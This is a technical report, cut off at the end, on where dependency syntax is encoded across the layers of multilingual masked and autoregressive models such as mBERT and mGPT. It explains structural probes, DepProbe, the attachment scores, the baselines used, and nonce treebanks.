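# Where Syntax Sits in Multilingual Language Models: Dependency Information Across the Layers of Masked and Autoregressive Models

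## What is being compared, and how is a dependency tree read from a layer?

Syntactic probing measures how much of a sentence's grammatical structure a simple classifier can recover from a language model's internal vectors. Current language models turn each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revise it in a fixed series of steps called layers. They train on plain text, without grammatical annotations. To test whether the vectors carry grammatical structure anyway, researchers freeze the model, collect the vectors from one layer, and train a small supervised model, called a probe, to predict the structure from them. Repeating this for each layer gives a curve of scores against depth, which in many models peaks near the middle.

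This report compares masked and autoregressive language models. Masked models process the whole sentence at once, and the main multilingual example is mBERT, which Google released in 2018. Autoregressive models use only the words up to the current one, and mGPT, from 2022, is a multilingual example. Neither mBERT nor mGPT is close to the state of the art in 2026, but both have public weights and researchers have run the same probe on both. This makes them convenient for studying how access to later words affects which layers encode syntax.

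### Dependency trees and Universal Dependencies

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to another word called its head, and each link has a label. The root is usually the main verb. In "why does my snake refuse to eat ?", an example from *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023), the root is "refuse".

| Word | Head | Label | Depth |
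|---|---|---|---|
| why | refuse | advmod (adverbial modifier) | 1 |
| does | refuse | aux (auxiliary) | 1 |
| my | snake | nmod (here a possessive) | 2 |
| snake | refuse | nsubj (subject) | 1 |
| refuse | none | root | 0 |
| to | eat | mark (marker of a subordinate clause) | 2 |
| eat | refuse | xcomp (clause without its own subject) | 1 |
| ? | refuse | punct (punctuation) | 1 |

Depth is the number of links between a word and the root. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "My" and "to" are four links apart, because the path goes up from "my" to "snake" and "refuse", then down to "eat" and "to".

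The labels come from Universal Dependencies (UD), which *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently. UD splits text into words, gives each word a dictionary form, a part of speech and morphological features, and links the words syntactically, using the same 37 relation labels for all languages. A collection of sentences annotated this way is called a treebank, and in 2020 UD had treebanks for 90 languages. Without a shared scheme, probe scores for Arabic and Finnish would measure performance on two different tasks.

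Grammarians disagree about some of UD's conventions. UD treats content words as heads, so "does" depends on "refuse" and "to" depends on "eat". Another tradition would make the auxiliary the head. A model could represent the grouping of the words accurately but encode a different word as the head of a pair than UD does, which affects how the scores below should be interpreted.

### What each model sees and what its last layer predicts

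mBERT and mGPT are both transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. This is layer 0, the embedding layer. In BERT, the English model on which mBERT is patterned, the layer-0 vector is a sum: Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add a vector for the token, a vector for its position, and a vector marking which of two input segments it belongs to. At that point the vector for "snake" contains nothing about "refuse".

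In every later layer, an attention step computes, for each position, a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the current vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector, so the vector changes incrementally and information from early layers can survive into late ones. After layer 1, the vector for "snake" can contain information about the words it drew on, and after layer 2 it can also contain information that those words' vectors took from other words in layer 1.

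The models differ in which positions the attention step can reach. In mBERT it reaches the whole input, while in a GPT-style model each position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left. Google's release notes for BERT, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), illustrate this with the sentence "I made a bank deposit", where a left-to-right model builds its context for "bank" from "I made a" but not from "deposit", which would show what kind of bank is meant. In the snake question, mGPT's vector for "why" depends on "why" alone at every layer because nothing precedes it, so it cannot draw on the word's head, which comes four words later.

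The two training tasks also use the final layer to predict different tokens, and neither uses grammatical labels as targets. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues choose 15% of the tokens at random, then replace 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leave 10% unchanged. A classifier over the whole vocabulary then uses the final vector at each chosen position to predict the original token. BERT has a second task, deciding whether one stretch of text really followed another, which uses the vector of a special symbol at the start. An autoregressive model has one task, which is to predict the next token from the final vector at every position. At the position of "snake", then, mBERT's last layer has to support a prediction of "snake" itself, whereas mGPT's has to support a prediction of the next token, "refuse".

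mBERT has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 dimensions. According to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the model card, its training text is the 104 largest Wikipedias, with the larger languages under-sampled and the smaller ones over-sampled so that English does not swamp the rest. Google's notes list 110 million parameters, the figure for the English model; mBERT's much larger vocabulary brings the real total closer to 180 million.

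mGPT is several times bigger. Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, trained two versions on 61 languages from 25 language families, with a design copied from GPT-3. The smaller version has 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions, and it is the one that Arps and colleagues probe. The larger has 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. The training corpus combines Wikipedia with C4, a filtered crawl of the web, for 600 gigabytes in all, and the models saw 400 billion tokens in windows of 512. Shliazhko and colleagues made a point of including languages of Russia and its neighbours, such as Tatar, Yakut and Buryat. One detail of the architecture matters for anyone reading scores layer by layer: dense attention layers alternate with sparse ones, in which a position can draw on only some of the earlier positions.

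The two models differ in size, data and vocabulary as well as in training objective, so a gap between their scores does not by itself show which difference caused it.

The smaller mGPT has 24 layers and mBERT has 12, so the same layer number falls at different depths in the two models. Their layers can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 3 of mBERT and layer 6 of mGPT, for example, both have a relative depth of 0.25. Equal relative depth does not mean equal processing, however. At 0.5, mGPT has already run 12 rounds of attention, as many as mBERT runs in total.

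### The structural probe

A dependency tree is discrete and a layer outputs vectors, so a probe needs a hypothesis about how vectors could represent a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that the distances between vectors represent it. If the distance between two word vectors equalled the number of links between the words in the tree, joining every pair of words at distance 1 would recover the tree. Raw vectors also encode meaning, spelling and much else, so their distances cannot be expected to match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore hypothesized only that some linear transformation, the same one for every sentence, maps the vectors to a space where the distances do match.

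Write $h_i$ for the vector of word $i$ at the chosen layer, with $m$ dimensions (768 in mBERT). When the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, the usual practice is to average the vectors of the pieces. The probe consists of a single matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, and it defines a squared distance between two words:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

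To compute it, we subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by $B$, square each of the $k$ resulting numbers, and add the squares.

Training adjusts $B$ so that these squared distances approach the true tree distances $d_T$ in a treebank:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences, not the layers, and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. Dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences, which contain many more word pairs, from dominating the sum. Each layer has its own probe, and training updates only $B$ while the language model stays frozen.

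The test is strict because the loss includes every pair of words, even pairs that share no link. For a high score, "my" must be far from "to" in the space as well as close to "snake".

The predicted distances for a new sentence will not be whole numbers, so the probe needs a rule for turning them into a tree. Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words without forming a loop and has the smallest total distance.

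Hewitt and Manning report that squaring the distance works better in practice and leave the reason open. Geometry explains at least part of it, as the snake question shows. "Why", "snake" and "eat" are each one link from "refuse" and two links from one another. With ordinary distance, "why" and "snake" can be two apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of "refuse". "Eat" would then have to lie opposite both of them, which is impossible. Squared distance avoids this problem if each link has its own perpendicular direction. With "refuse" at the origin, "why" goes to (1, 0, 0), "snake" to (0, 1, 0), and "my", which hangs from "snake", to (0, 1, 1). The squared distance from "why" to "snake" is 1 + 1 = 2, and from "why" to "my" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, both matching the number of links. Any tree fits this way, given enough dimensions. Squaring keeps distances in the same order, so it affects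 how well the probe can fit its target but not how one decodes the tree afterwards.

The number of rows $k$ sets the maximum number of dimensions the probe can use. Hewitt and Manning found no gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, and 128 has become a common setting. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) applies the method to mBERT and UD trees, and calls the space that $B$ picks out the syntactic subspace.

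The probe is deliberately linear. A deep network given the same vectors would almost certainly parse more accurately, as Hewitt and Manning concede, but its accuracy would be weaker evidence of how the layer arranges its information, because the network could do much of the parsing itself.

### Adding direction and labels

Distance is symmetric. It can link "my" and "snake", but it cannot tell which of them is the head. For this Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, the depth probe, with a matrix of its own, $C$, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth:

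$$\|Ch_i\|^2\approx \text{depth}(w_i)$$

The word with the smallest value is the predicted root, and when two words are linked, the deeper one is the dependent. In the snake question, the targets are 0 for "refuse", 2 for "my" and "to", and 1 for everything else. A later method, DirProbe, combines the two matrices to produce trees that are directed but still unlabeled. It takes the shallowest word as root, forbids any link from a deeper head to a shallower dependent, and searches for the best tree among the remaining links.

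DepProbe, which Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) introduced in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, supplies both direction and labels and does without the depth matrix. It keeps $B$ and adds a matrix $L$ with one row for each of the 37 UD relations. Every word has exactly one link leading up to its head (the root counts as having a link labelled "root"), so labelling the links reduces to labelling the words:

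$$p(r_i=l_k\mid w_i)=\mathrm{softmax}(Lh_i)_k$$

The softmax function turns the 37 scores for a word into probabilities. Training $L$ is ordinary classification against the treebank's labels. The loss for $B$ is that of the structural probe, except that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fit the plain distance $d_B$, rather than its square, to the tree distance. By the argument above, the plain distance cannot fit most trees exactly. Decoding can still succeed because it depends only on the order of the distances, but numbers from the two probes are not interchangeable.

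To build a tree, DepProbe first takes as root the word to which $L$ gives the highest probability of the label "root". Then, of all pairs with one word in the tree and one outside it, it picks the pair with the smallest distance and attaches the outside word to the inside one. The new word receives its most probable label other than "root". This repeats until every word is in the tree. Links always point away from the root.

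This procedure is Prim's algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, started from a chosen word. Ties aside, the choice of root therefore affects only the direction of the links, not which words are linked.

On mBERT, DepProbe has 768 × (128 + 37) = 126,720 trainable weights. The full parser that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use as an upper bound has 183 million. On the 24-layer mGPT, which has wider vectors, DepProbe has 337,920 weights.

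### A worked example

Arps and colleagues print the correct distances for the snake question. A distance is the same in both directions, so each pair of words needs only one entry:

| | refuse | snake | eat | my | to | why | does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **snake** | 1 | | | | | | |
| **eat** | 1 | 2 | | | | | |
| **my** | 2 | 1 | 3 | | | | |
| **to** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | | | |
| **why** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | | |
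| **does** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | |
| **?** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the probe predicts exactly these numbers and $L$ picks "refuse" as the root. The column for "refuse" has a 1 beside "snake", "eat", "why", "does" and "?", so these five words join the tree first, all with "refuse" as head. The remaining words, "my" and "to", then attach to "snake" and "eat" respectively, because each pair has an entry of 1, the smallest that connects the remaining word to the tree. The tree is then complete and matches the treebank.

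Suppose the probe mistakenly places "my" 1.4 from "snake" and 1.2 from "refuse", with every other distance as before. "Refuse" is then the nearer word when "my" is attached, so "my" becomes a dependent of the verb. Four measures score this error differently.

UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of the correct tree's links that the prediction contains, ignoring direction and label. For example, an eight-word sentence has seven links, so a prediction that contains six of them scores 6/7, or 85.7%.

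UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, is the share of words assigned the correct head. It conventionally includes the root, whose correct head is an artificial node above the sentence. A parse with seven of eight heads correct has a UAS of 87.5%.

Relation accuracy (RelAcc) is the share of words whose upward link has the correct label, whether or not the head is right. If $L$ still labels "my" as nmod, RelAcc is 8/8. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words with both the correct head and the correct label, and here it equals UAS at 87.5%.

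If "eat" is also mislabelled as ccomp, a clause that has its own subject, instead of xcomp, UAS does not change because the heads are the same. RelAcc falls to 7/8, and LAS falls to 6/8 because "my" has the wrong head and "eat" has the wrong label.

If the distances are perfect again but $L$ makes "eat" the root, all seven links remain and UUAS is 100%. But the link between "eat" and "refuse" now points the wrong way, and both words have the wrong head and the wrong label.

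| Prediction | UUAS | UAS | RelAcc | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "my" attached to "refuse" | 85.7 | 87.5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| The same, with "eat" mislabelled | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Correct distances, "eat" taken as root | 100 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The last row is a reason to compare studies cautiously, because a model can score very well on undirected links and much worse once direction counts. Hewitt and Manning regard the leniency of the undirected measure as partly a virtue, because it does not penalise a model for following a different convention on whether auxiliaries and prepositions are heads.

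Some papers also report a rank correlation. For each word, Hewitt and Manning rank all the other words by predicted distance and by true distance, then compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They average the correlations first over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. The result mostly reflects the overall layout of the tree, so a single wrong link barely lowers it. In the faulty prediction, "snake" and "refuse" have changed places at the top of the list for "my", but the correlation for that word is still 0.96. The corresponding measures for the depth probe are a rank correlation for the order of the depths and the percentage of sentences in which the probe finds the root.

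UUAS also depends on whether punctuation is counted. Hewitt and Manning leave it out when they compute UUAS, whereas Müller-Eberstein and colleagues train and score on it. Leaving out the question mark lowers UUAS from 85.7% to 83.3% for the same mistake, because the misplaced "my" is then one wrong link in six instead of one in seven. The annotation varies too. Hewitt and Manning worked on English newspaper text with Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD, so a few points' difference between their scores and someone else's may have nothing to do with the language model.

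### Why a score needs a baseline

A probe learns from thousands of correctly parsed sentences, and much of a dependency tree can be guessed without understanding the sentence. The simplest guess links each word to the next. For the snake question, this gets three of the seven links right ("my"–"snake", "snake"–"refuse" and "to"–"eat"), a UUAS of 43%, without a language model. Any vectors that encode word order should allow a probe to do about as well. Word identity also helps. A probe that has learned that "my" nearly always carries the label nmod will label it correctly in almost any sentence.

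Hewitt's (2019) blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* distinguishes whether a model has learned a structure from whether it encodes that structure in a form that a given probe can extract. A probe can test only the second, and its result has to be compared with a baseline. Hewitt and Manning want baselines that contain features useful to a parser but could not parse by themselves. Two kinds of baseline recur in the work on mBERT and mGPT.

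One baseline is the embedding layer, layer 0. Running the same probe on it shows how much of the score comes from the words themselves, before attention adds information from neighbouring words. Any higher score in a later layer must come from context.

The other is a model with the same architecture and random weights. Its attention steps still blend each word with its surroundings, though in an arbitrary way, and the probe still trains on the full treebank. Its score therefore shows how much the architecture and probe can achieve together when the model has learned nothing from text. Arps and colleagues use two versions of mBERT, one in which every parameter is random and another that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. Chi and colleagues use the second kind and keep the position vectors as well. The gap between the trained model and a fully random one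 includes everything the model learned in training about individual words, whereas the gap with a model that keeps the trained embeddings reflects only what the trained layers add.

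## Where does dependency information peak in multilingual BERT and similar masked models?

In mBERT, probes recover dependency trees most accurately from layers 6 to 8 of 12, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.67. This holds for more than 30 languages and several kinds of probe. The first evidence came from English BERT.

### Estimates from English BERT

Hewitt and Manning probed every layer of two English models. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, layer 7 gave a UUAS of 79.8%. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, did best at layers 15 and 16, with 82.5% and 81.7%. On the same sentences, a baseline that links each word to the next scored 48.9%, and the strongest baseline, a recurrent network with random weights, scored 59.8%. Layer 16 scored slightly higher than layer 15 on rank correlation and on finding the root, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses layer 16 as BERT-large's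 best layer for dependency structure.

A probe on one layer can miss information that lies partly in other layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) therefore gave their probes several layers at once and estimated how much each layer contributed. Their dependency probe takes the vectors of two linked words and predicts the label of the link, so it does not have to find the head.

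One estimate comes from mixing weights. The probe reads a weighted sum of all the layers:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s_\ell\,h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ scales the whole sum. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive, add up to 1, and are trained with the rest of the probe. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The task's "center of gravity" is the average layer number weighted by $s_\ell$, or $\sum_\ell \ell\,s_\ell$.

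The other estimate, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. One has only layer 0, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a three-layer model scores 70 with layer 0 alone, then 80, 88 and 90 as its three layers are added. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is (10 + 16 + 6)/20 = 1.6. The last layer could still be the best to probe by itself, but it has little weight in this average because the easy cases can already be solved using the earlier layers.

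The two estimates differed in this way for BERT-large, where the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many examples early on. Both estimates still put the tasks in the same order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, whereas some semantic tasks drew almost evenly on the whole network. BERT-base showed the same order at about the same relative depths, which is a reason to compare models of this family by relative depth rather than layer number.

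### Tree structure in many languages

Chi and colleagues trained structural probes on mBERT in 11 languages. Seven are European (Spanish, French, English, German, Czech, Latvian and Finnish), and the others are Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Indonesian. The best layer was 7 or 8 in every language. The average UUAS was 76.8%, compared with 52.9% for a copy of mBERT with random layers above the trained embeddings and 47.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next. The random copy scored about the same at every layer, so the rise and fall across the trained model's layers comes from training rather than from stacking 12 layers.

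The height of the peak varied much more than its position. Czech reached 83.7% and Chinese only 66.3%. Czech, English, French, German and Spanish averaged about 82%, and the other six languages about 73%. Some of this variation reflects how hard the trees are to guess. In Arabic, neighbouring words are often linked, so a chain connecting each word to the next scored 57.1%, and the probe's 72.8% was only 16 points higher. In German the probe beat the better baseline by 28 points. The languages differed less on rank correlation, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, so mBERT's vectors preserved most of the tree's overall layout even where they gave fewer correct links.

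In mBERT, as in English BERT, dimensions beyond about the first 64 to 128 added nothing useful, so tree distance is encoded in at most about a sixth of the space.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, probed for directed trees in 13 languages, using the method now called DirProbe. Layers 7 and 8 were again the best, which they note is higher than the layers 5 and 6 they take from Tenney and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, because Tenney and colleagues summarised contributions from all layers and tested labels, while Kulmizev and colleagues looked for the single layer with the best trees. A weighted sum of all 12 layers usually beat any one of them, so even the best layer lacks some syntactic information that others contain.

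### Links, labels and word meaning

DepProbe has separate matrices for links and labels, so it can be used to find the layer where each peaks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained it on every layer of mBERT with an English treebank. Links were easiest to recover around layer 6, at 78% UUAS, and labels around layer 7, at 86% accuracy. Scores varied by only about 0.1 points across three random starting points. The researchers then used these two layers for 13 languages without repeating the search in each, so the evidence for the one-layer gap between links and labels comes only from English. With this setting, DepProbe averaged 67% UAS and 60% LAS when trained and tested on the same language. A full parser, which also retrains mBERT, averaged 91% and 88%.

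Dependency labels have been studied more widely. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) covered 24 languages. They took the correct head-dependent pairs from each treebank, subtracted the dependent's vector from the head's, and trained a linear classifier to predict the relation from the difference. Across the languages, the classifier was most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Its layer-7 accuracy ranged from 70.8% in Vietnamese, which has a small treebank, to 92.5% in Portuguese.

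The baselines show that many of the labels can be predicted from the words alone. In English, the score was 69.2% at layer 0 and 88.0% at layer 7. In Finnish, it was 49.9% and 79.3%. Finnish gained more from context (29 points against 19) but still scored lower at layer 7. Xu and colleagues suggest that poor tokenization may explain the low scores of languages with rich morphology, such as Finnish, Estonian and Turkish.

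Information about word meaning peaks in an earlier layer of mBERT than dependency information does. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021) used the same kind of probe in nine languages to recover both dependency trees and the hierarchy of word senses in WordNet, a lexical database in which "dog" sits below "canine" and "canine" below "mammal". Layer 7 was best for dependencies and layer 5 for the word hierarchy. Because the model and the type of probe were the same, this difference is better evidence of an ordering than a comparison between separate studies would be.

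### Other masked models and another grammar

The mBERT results on dependencies so far all use UD or a similar scheme. Kumar, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Do Multilingual Transformers Encode Paninian Grammatical Relations?*, used a scheme from the Indian grammatical tradition that goes back to Pāṇini. Its central relations, called kārakas, link a verb to its participants and match neither UD relations nor purely semantic roles. In "key opened the door", for example, the key is semantically an instrument, but the scheme labels it *karta*, the relation that usually marks the agent.

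Kumar and colleagues compared mBERT with two other 12-layer masked models: XLM-RoBERTa, which is also broadly multilingual, and IndicBERT-v2, which is built for Indian languages. Their probe is a small parser with a non-linear layer, so its scores are not comparable with those of the linear probes above. The table gives the highest LAS for each language, with the layer in brackets.

| Language | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | IndicBERT-v2 |
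|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 59.1 (7) | 61.6 (8) | 62.1 (5 and 6) |
| Urdu | 47.9 (7) | 48.1 (7) | 36.6 (5) |
| Kannada | 38.0 (7) | 39.1 (8) | 40.0 (6) |
| Malayalam | 31.7 (7) | 30.0 (6) | 30.9 (6) |
| Marathi | 27.4 (6) | 23.3 (8) | 19.1 (6) |
| Bengali | 24.5 (7) | 24.1 (6) | 20.8 (6) |
| Telugu | 5.9 (7) | 6.2 (8) | 4.0 (5) |

Kumar and colleagues summarise the peak as falling in layers 6 to 9. None of the 21 combinations peaks at layer 9, but the curves are so flat near their peaks that the wider range is a fair description. For Hindi in mBERT, layers 6 to 9 score 58.0, 59.1, 58.6 and 57.6. In XLM-RoBERTa, the same four layers score within a point of each other.

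The differences between languages depend partly on the amount of probe training data. The Hindi probe trained on nearly 20,000 sentences and the Telugu probe on about 1,500, and Telugu's scores are too low for its best layer to mean much. Other factors matter too, since Urdu scored higher than Kannada in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa with about half as many sentences. Comparing models on the same language is safer because the treebank and probe design stay the same. Within each language, IndicBERT-v2 peaks one or two layers earlier than mBERT, except in Marathi, where both peak at layer 6.

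Kumar and colleagues also probed for parts of speech. Accuracy on that task often levelled off between layers 3 and 9, before the dependency scores peaked.

### How far the peak moves

Converted to relative depth, the best layers are as follows:

| Model | What the probe recovers | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | links, English | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| BERT-large | links, English | 15–16 of 24 | 0.63–0.67 |
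| mBERT | links, 11 languages | 7–8 of 12 | 0.58–0.67 |
| mBERT | directed links, 13 languages | 7–8 of 12 | 0.58–0.67 |
| mBERT | links, English (DepProbe) | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| mBERT | labels, English (DepProbe) | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| mBERT | labels of known links, 24 languages | 7–8 of 12 | 0.58–0.67 |
| mBERT | WordNet hierarchy, 9 languages | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |
| mBERT | Paninian trees, 7 languages | 6–7 of 12 | 0.50–0.58 |
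| XLM-RoBERTa | Paninian trees, 7 languages | 6–8 of 12 | 0.50–0.67 |
| IndicBERT-v2 | Paninian trees, 7 languages | 5–6 of 12 | 0.42–0.50 |

Within any one study of mBERT, changing the language moves the peak by about one layer, while changing the model or the linguistic property can move it by two. However, information about English dependency links in mBERT peaks at layer 7 or 8 in Chi and colleagues' study and at layer 6 in Müller-Eberstein and colleagues', though both use UD trees. The probes differ in how they measure distance and whether they count punctuation. A one-layer difference between two studies is therefore too small to attribute to the language or the model.

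### Do the languages share one syntactic subspace?

Dependency information could peak at the same layer for two languages and still be encoded in different directions of the vector space. To test this, Chi and colleagues trained a probe on some languages and evaluated it on another. If the probe still works, the dimensions it relies on must carry syntax in the new language too. The table shows UUAS for three target languages and the average over all 11.

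| Trained on | English | French | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target language | 80.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| All 11 languages together | 75.9 | 80.3 | 57.8 | 74.1 |
| The 10 other languages | 68.9 | 76.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| The best single other language | 65.4 | 74.3 | 51.1 | 68.5 |
| Better of the two baselines | 57.4 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 54.9 |

On average, a probe trained without any trees from the target language improved on the baseline by about 70% as much as a probe trained on that language. For Chinese, it improved only about a third as much. The figures for the best single source language are somewhat optimistic, because Chi and colleagues picked that language after seeing the results.

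Transfer could also succeed simply because two languages have similar word order. Chi and colleagues checked this with French adjectives, which can come before or after the noun. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first recovered 84% of the links to French adjectives before the noun and 86% of those after it. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order recovered 87% and 88%. For this relation, at least, the shared dimensions do not depend on word order.

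Chi and colleagues also measured how closely the subspaces of different languages align, using principal angles, which are 0° where two subspaces coincide and 90° where they are perpendicular. Smaller angles correlated with better transfer, at an average rank correlation of 0.78. The subspace also contains information about dependency labels. When they plotted the difference between head and dependent vectors within it, the points formed clusters that largely matched UD relations across languages, although the structural probe was not trained on labels.

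Limisiewicz and Mareček found that sharing has limits. They split the probe's matrix into a rotation $V$, which turns the space without changing any distances, and a list of scaling factors $\bar d$, which stretch or shrink each axis:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=\big\|\bar d\odot V^{\top}(h_i-h_j)\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. With a separate probe for each language, the average rank correlation for dependency distances was 0.828. Sharing both $V$ and $\bar d$ across languages lowered this average by 0.015. The correlation did not fall for English or Finnish, but it fell by 0.039 for Chinese, 0.032 for Basque and 0.027 for Arabic. The drop was generally larger for languages that are grammatically less similar to English.

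When each language had its own rotation and shared only the scaling factors, the average loss disappeared. Limisiewicz and Mareček take this as a sign that the languages have the same syntactic geometry in different orientations. The test is fairly weak because the rotation contains nearly all of the probe's parameters. Sharing the scaling factors requires only that each language spread its syntax over a similar number of axes in similar proportions.

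The fully shared probe was still good enough to parse new languages. Trained on the eight other languages, it reached 71% UAS on Slovene, 57% on Arabic and 53% on Chinese. In four of the five languages tested, it beat earlier results from larger mBERT-based parsers that also had no training sentences in the target language.

Some of this sharing extends to languages outside mBERT's training data. In *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*, Lowphansirikul, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) used a method that builds a tree without a trained probe, based on how much masking one word changes another word's vector. With mBERT's best layer, the average UUAS was 59.6% for languages in its training data and 55.8% for languages outside it. The amount of text made little difference among the languages in the training data. Those with up to 50 megabytes averaged 58.5%,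 and those with more than 200 megabytes averaged 60.2%. Links between neighbouring words, which are easy to guess in any language, probably account for much of each score and make the gaps look smaller than they would on harder links.

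## What does the direct comparison of mBERT and mGPT show?

mBERT's middle-layer peak could come from the transformer design, which mGPT shares, or from masked training, which mGPT lacks. Arps and colleagues ran DepProbe on both models in five languages in 2023, and Arps and colleagues published a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. For English, mGPT also does best halfway up, at layer 12 of 24, but its curve for links is nearly flat. mBERT finds heads more accurately in four of the five languages, though its lead in German is only 0.2 points. On sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, both models score lower, and mGPT loses more.

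### Building the nonce treebanks

A probe can find the right link without using grammar. In "why does my snake refuse to eat ?", the snake is the only thing mentioned that could refuse or eat, so knowledge about snakes is enough to pick the subject. If mBERT's vectors contain that knowledge, a probe may learn to rely on it. Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning with sentences such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957), which is grammatical but nonsensical. If a model encodes syntax independently of meaning, a probe should recover the tree of such a sentence about as well as that of any other.

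Arps and colleagues generate these nonce sentences automatically with a method called SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies). SPUD takes a UD treebank and replaces nouns, proper names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs while keeping each sentence's tree. Each replacement must occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. SPUD can therefore replace a verb that has a subject and an object only with another verb that has both. It then uses morphological dictionaries to find the right form of the new word. In an example from Arps (2023), *Creating Nonsensical Dependency Treebanks for Multiple Languages*, "We have an entire new set" becomes "We kidnap a pregnant international fire". The article changes from "an" to "a" to suit the new adjective.

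Other languages need their own rules. In French, *le* and *la* must shorten to *l'* before a vowel, and an adjective that follows its noun can only replace another that also follows its noun. In German, the new adjective must have the same ending as the old one. In Arabic, the only special step is removing the diacritics, which allows more replacements. The Russian sentences have a known flaw. Some Russian verbs take an accusative object and others a genitive one, and the method does not check which, so some objects are in the wrong case. Linguistically trained native speakers reviewed at least 100 sentence pairs per language over two or three rounds, and the researchers revised the rules after each round.

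Much earlier work on nonce data matched replacement words only by part of speech. An intransitive verb can then replace a transitive one and leave an object that the new verb cannot take, so a lower probe score may reflect broken grammar instead of missing meaning. To measure this effect, Arps and colleagues also built a version of the English and German data that ignores dependency relations. For mBERT in English, LAS is 67.9% on the original sentences, 63.8% on SPUD and 59.2% on the cruder version. More than half of the cruder version's drop therefore disappears when the replacements fit their syntactic context. The corresponding German scores are 80.2%, 76.2% and 75.0%.

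SPUD weakens the cues from meaning but doesn't remove all of them. It leaves function words and punctuation unchanged, so it replaces only between 36% (French) and 47% (Arabic) of all tokens. Verbs are the hardest to replace because many occur with an unusual set of dependents. SPUD replaces between 46% (Russian) and 66% (Arabic) of them, so a large share of the nonce sentences keep their original verb.

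### How predictable are the nonce sentences?

Before probing, Arps and colleagues checked whether the models find the new sentences improbable. For mGPT they used perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and higher values mean a less predictable sentence. mBERT does not predict from left to right, so the researchers masked each token in turn and used its probability given all the others to compute a pseudo-perplexity. They then divided each nonce sentence's score by the original sentence's score.

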